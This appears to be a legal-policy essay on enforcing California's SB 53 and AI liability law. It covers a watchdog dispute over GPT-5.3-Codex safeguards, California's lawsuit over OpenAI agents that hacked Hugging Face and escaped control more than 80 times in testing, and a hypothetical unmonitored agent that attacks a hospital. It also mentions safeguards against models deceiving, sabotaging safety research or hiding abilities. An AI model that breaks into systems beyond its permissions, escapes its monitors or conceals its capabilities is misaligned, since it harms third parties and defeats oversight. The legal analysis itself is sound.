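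Penalties would exceed the gain only if a court found 63 violations. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, but California courts have counted them under other laws. The state's Unfair Competition Law allows only $2,500 per violation, but in *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties over pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication. If a judge counted false statements under SB 53 in a similar way, the total could be large, but a single skipped test would give the judge far fewer violations to count.

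An injunction could cost the company far more. SB 53 does not expressly provide for one, but the Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and a practice is unlawful if it violates another statute. The attorney general could argue that violating SB 53 also violates the Unfair Competition Law, and ask a judge to halt the release until the company has run its test. A month's delay would cost the company in the example about $270 million.

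A private person can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law if she lost money or property because of the violation, although she can get only an injunction or her money back, not damages. SB 53 reserves only the civil penalty for the attorney general and preserves remedies under existing law, though a developer would object that it leaves enforcement to him. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed customers to bring an unfair competition claim over violations of a federal banking law, even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under that law directly.

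Bad publicity can also cost a developer more than a fine. After the July breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training and tightened security. It described the result as "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI may have acted partly out of concern about its own models or about lawsuits, so publicity may not explain the whole response. The public did not learn of the attack through SB 53. Hugging Face detected it, and OpenAI later revealed that its own agents were responsible. Publicity strongly restrains a developer after a visible accident but does little about a failure that stays inside the company.

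### The first public accusation under SB 53

In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. The dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had released the week before (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, which requires special safeguards to prevent models with that rating from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

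OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work on its own for extended periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in OpenAI's tests, and the company's safety advisers agreed. OpenAI also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world in completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents, did not find them ambiguous.

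A court would have to decide who benefits when a framework is unclear. OpenAI could argue that it should not pay a penalty for a reasonable reading of its own document. The state could point to section 5 of SB 53, which requires courts to interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes. OpenAI complied if its clarification only explained what the framework already meant, but if the clarification changed the meaning, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

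The accusation is good evidence that outsiders will read these documents. Within days, a small nonprofit had compared a framework with a safety report and found an apparent conflict. But it could not see whether the safeguards existed or rerun the tests for autonomy, so it could not determine whether the conflict was real. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, found the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it, as long as it follows the plan and describes it honestly.

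### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The July breach prompted stronger action, though mostly under other laws. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the breach fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener called that gap a mistake. The state has a fair argument that the provision on deceptive models did cover the breach, but a lawsuit that depended on that argument would be risky.

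California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. An OpenAI spokesman said the company looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

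Bonta sued on November 16. California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes three allegations that bear on disclosure:

- OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising secure testing and robust monitoring, while failing to follow its own internal policies.
- OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
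- It answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, not SB 53. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of a community. The standard example is a factory that stores explosives near houses. A court can order the factory to move them before they explode, so nuisance law is useful against a catastrophe that has not happened. Courts have been wary of applying it to products, and in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment for that reason. But Bonta is challenging how OpenAI runs its tests, which is more like storing explosives than selling a drug.

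California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) adds that the order would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments, and that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation. The penalties would total $200,000 if a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, but could reach $250 million if it instead counted 100,000 customers who had read a misleading promise.

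OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The allegations are unproven. In those reports, OpenAI at least disclosed much more about July than SB 53 would have required.

The figure of 80 still supports a serious criticism of SB 53, whose narrow definition of an incident leaves out many losses of control. If the law required developers to report every loss of control, the state would have heard about each one within 15 days of its discovery. Instead, the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office still did not know the full scope of the problem when it sued, because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions.

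In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into another company's systems, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI by raising costs for newer competitors, though he thought the protections might also be necessary. Lawmakers could avoid most of that problem by applying the monitoring duty only to developers above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold.

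Other states have acted without a frontier law. Florida sued over ChatGPT in June, with claims that include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). It later asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it (Tom's Hardware, *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*). Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena about the July breach (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026), and a group of 15 states asked OpenAI for information (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

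Bonta also has influence over OpenAI that he lacks over its competitors. His office reviewed OpenAI's 2025 restructuring because a nonprofit controlled the company. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), he said he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". The concessions did not prevent the breach nine months later.

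### When breaking a safety law makes a product defective

The AI LEAD Act would also let people who sue a developer use its violations of SB 53 as evidence. Under section 101(b)(4) of the bill, a product that does not comply with an applicable "product safety statute or administrative regulation" counts as defective in a negligent design suit, with respect to the risks that the statute was meant to reduce. A similar rule applies to suits over inadequate warnings. Compliance helps a developer much less. A court may treat it as evidence that the product was safe, but the claimant can still win.

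The bill does not define a product safety statute, so courts would have to decide whether SB 53 is one. Claimants would argue that the purpose of SB 53 is to reduce catastrophic risk and that it requires developers to carry out the safeguards in their frameworks. Developers would answer that the rule asks whether the *product* complied, while SB 53 mostly regulates documents. The sensible approach is to look at the particular duty that the developer broke:

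| Violation of SB 53 | Likely effect in a suit under the AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|
| Releasing a model without a safeguard that the framework required | Good argument for a defect, because the model itself lacks something the developer had to include |
| Skipping a promised test | Uncertain. The bill treats testing as part of a product's design, but the untested model may be identical to a tested one |
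| Making a false public statement about the model's dangers | Weak argument for a design defect, better for an inadequate warning |
| Reporting an incident late | Little effect, because the delay does not change the model |

The rule would not help the parents in a case like *Raine*, because SB 53 was not meant to prevent self-harm. A harder case would be a chemical attack that killed 12 people. The developer would argue that SB 53 addresses only disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The victims' families could reply that a missing safeguard against chemical weapons creates the same danger however many people die. The families have the better argument if the attack could easily have killed many more.

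A claimant would still have to prove that the defect caused her harm. The developer might also argue that a defect established by statute does not prove a lack of reasonable care, which a negligent design claim separately requires. Courts would probably reject that argument, because accepting it would mean the rule added little to a suit.

### Negligence per se in California and New York

Existing state law has a similar rule, called negligence per se, under which a court can treat the violation of a safety statute as a lack of reasonable care. For example, a driver who runs a red light and hits a pedestrian cannot easily argue that a careful driver would have done the same. In California the violation creates only a presumption, as it would have under SB 1047. A developer could rebut it by showing that it did what a reasonable company trying to obey the law would have done.

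In New York, violating a state statute is negligence in itself, but violating a regulation is only some evidence of negligence, as the state's highest court explained in *Elliott v. City of New York* (2001). A duty in the RAISE Act would therefore help a claimant more than one that the state's new oversight office adds by rule.

Paperwork violations are a poor basis for negligence per se. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a chiropractor without a medical license injured a patient, and New York's highest court held that the missing license did not prove that he had treated her carelessly. A developer that failed to file a disclosure statement could likewise argue that the missing filing does not prove carelessness. That argument would not work for a developer that had left out a safeguard its framework required.

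Plaintiffs in AI cases already combine alleged statutory violations with product liability claims. The caption of Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026) lists both strict product liability and negligence under California's "Business Code", without identifying the section.

### A framework as evidence of care or as a warranty

A claimant can use a developer's safety framework in court even if no statute makes it binding. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court held that an employer's own safety rules can be evidence of what reasonable care requires. Jurors may still find that a company promised more or less than reasonable care requires.

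Claimants can also compare one company's framework with another's. If four developers have outside experts test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons and a fifth does not, the other four frameworks are evidence that the test is practical. A developer that matches the rest of the industry could still lose. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried radios. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an entire industry may lag behind what reasonable care requires.

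The AI LEAD Act might also turn a developer's framework into a warranty. It defines an express warranty as any material statement, promise or description "relating to" an AI system. Under ordinary sales law, a seller's promise to a buyer becomes a warranty only if it is part of the basis of their bargain. The bill has no such condition, so a person injured in an attack could perhaps enforce a promise even if she had neither read it nor bought the model. Reasonable care is no defense to a warranty claim, so the developer would be liable even if it broke the promise by accident.

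The claimant would need a promise about the model itself, such as "Our released models refuse requests for nerve agents," because a model can fail to match that description. "We aim to evaluate our models rigorously" is too vague and describes the company's conduct more than the product.

Using published commitments in lawsuits gives developers a reason to promise less, because each precise commitment is a possible ground for a suit and vague ones create almost none. New York's requirement to describe safeguards "in detail" limits this problem a little. A minimum standard set by a regulator would limit it much more, because every company would have to make the important promises.

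### What confidentiality keeps from claimants

SB 53 keeps incident reports, assessments of risks from internal use, and employees' warnings out of public records. An injured person therefore cannot use them to decide whether to sue, or to write a complaint detailed enough for a judge to let the case proceed.

After that point she has a better chance of getting the company's safety records. An exemption from a public records law does not normally stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its own relevant documents in a lawsuit. The company might ask the judge to keep trade secrets under seal, and the state might claim a separate privilege for reports in its files, but the company would find it hard to withhold its safety records altogether.

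SB 53 requires developers to keep the full text of redacted documents for five years, which may be too short for some lawsuits. Under the AI LEAD Act, a claimant has four years to sue from when she discovers the harm and its cause, and she might take years to link the harm to a particular model. Unless the developer expected a lawsuit or another law required it to keep the records, it could lawfully have deleted the full text before she filed.

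### A suit over a missing monitor

Suppose a company's framework promises that every agent capable of hacking will run with a monitor that halts attacks on hospitals. To make a new agent faster, the company releases it without the monitor. A criminal tells the agent to extort money from a hospital network and leaves it to work alone. The agent shuts the network down, and 60 patients die. The daughter of one of them sues under the AI LEAD Act:

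1. **The promise.** She finds the framework on the company's website. It names attacks on hospitals as a danger, so the company cannot easily claim that this one was unforeseeable.
2. **The violation.** The court orders the company to hand over its release records, which show that the monitor was missing. She argues that the agent violated SB 53 and was therefore defective.
3. **The alternative design.** In case the judge decides that SB 53 is not a product safety statute, she also offers the monitor as a reasonable alternative design. The company had already built it.
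4. **Causation.** Experts replay the attack with the monitor switched on, and it stops the agent in 85 of 100 runs. The monitor would therefore more likely than not have saved her father.
5. **Damages.** The jury awards her $8 million. If the families of the other 59 patients win the same amount, the company owes $480 million.

The company would owe the state at most $1 million for breaking its framework, or $2 million if it had also falsely announced that the monitor was in place. The lawsuits create nearly all the financial pressure in this example, but the framework provides much of the proof. Without it, the daughter would have to find out on her own that the monitor existed and persuade a jury that a careful company would have used it.

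If the framework had promised only to "consider appropriate monitoring", the company would not have violated SB 53 by leaving the monitor out. The daughter could still use the company's records to argue that the monitor was a safer design. But she could no longer argue that the agent was automatically defective, and the trial would depend much more on the experts.

### Bills that trade disclosure for protection from suits

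Some lawmakers would use disclosure to replace lawsuits rather than support them. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, Republican of Wyoming, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. Unless a developer acted recklessly, the bill would protect it from civil suits when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its AI to serve a client and the AI's error harms the client. In return, the developer would have to publish and update a description of how it tested the model, what the model's limits are, and which instructions shape the model's behavior.

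Suppose a hospital's AI system misses tumors in patients with dense tissue, and the developer has published that weakness. Supporters of the RISE Act would say the patient should sue the radiologist, because she could have read the warning and checked the scans herself. That is reasonable for a known weakness, but much less so for one the developer carelessly failed to discover, because the radiologist could not have found it either and the patient might then have nobody to sue. The bill would have little effect on catastrophic risk, because it covers AI used by professionals to serve clients, which excludes cases such as a terrorist using a chatbot.

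As first proposed in 2025, California's SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have required more than disclosure in return for legal protection. It would have let state-approved private organizations certify AI systems, and given developers of certified systems a defense against lawsuits over injury or property damage. The defense would have given companies a reason to join the voluntary program and pass its inspection. But the companies would have chosen and paid the certifiers, who would have had a commercial reason to be lenient, and victims could have lost their claims because of a poor inspection.

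The version of SB 813 that Newsom signed in September 2026 deals with independent audits. A good audit can help a developer in court even without a special defense, because jurors may treat it as evidence of care. The claimant can still present evidence that the auditor missed something, so rewarding an audit is safer than rewarding a certificate that ends the case.

Illinois's SB 3444 would go furthest, protecting a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if the developer had published its safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill defines critical harms as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. In July 2026, Illinois enacted a different frontier bill, SB 315.

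Three arguments support this trade. A developer cannot pay for the worst disasters, so the threat of damages deters it less there than elsewhere. A company that no longer feared negligence suits might also test its models more freely, because the results would be less likely to cost it money in court. And a clear rule would let investors estimate their risk.

But the threat of damages does give a developer some reason to spend on safety. The developer with $100 billion at stake would spend $30 million a year on a safeguard that halved the risk of a $1 trillion disaster. If it owed nothing for a disaster caused by its carelessness, it would lose that reason to buy even this cheap safeguard. The threshold would also be perverse, because at $10 million for each death, a careless developer would owe $990 million if its model killed 99 people and nothing if it killed 100.

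California and New York already require developers to publish safety frameworks without offering them immunity, so a state that granted immunity in exchange for a framework would be giving up its residents' claims for something it could require. Lawmakers who want to encourage testing could protect the test results instead, for example by barring claimants from using a test as evidence if the developer promptly reported the danger and fixed it before release. The developer would then have a reason to look for dangers and would still be liable for those it ignored.
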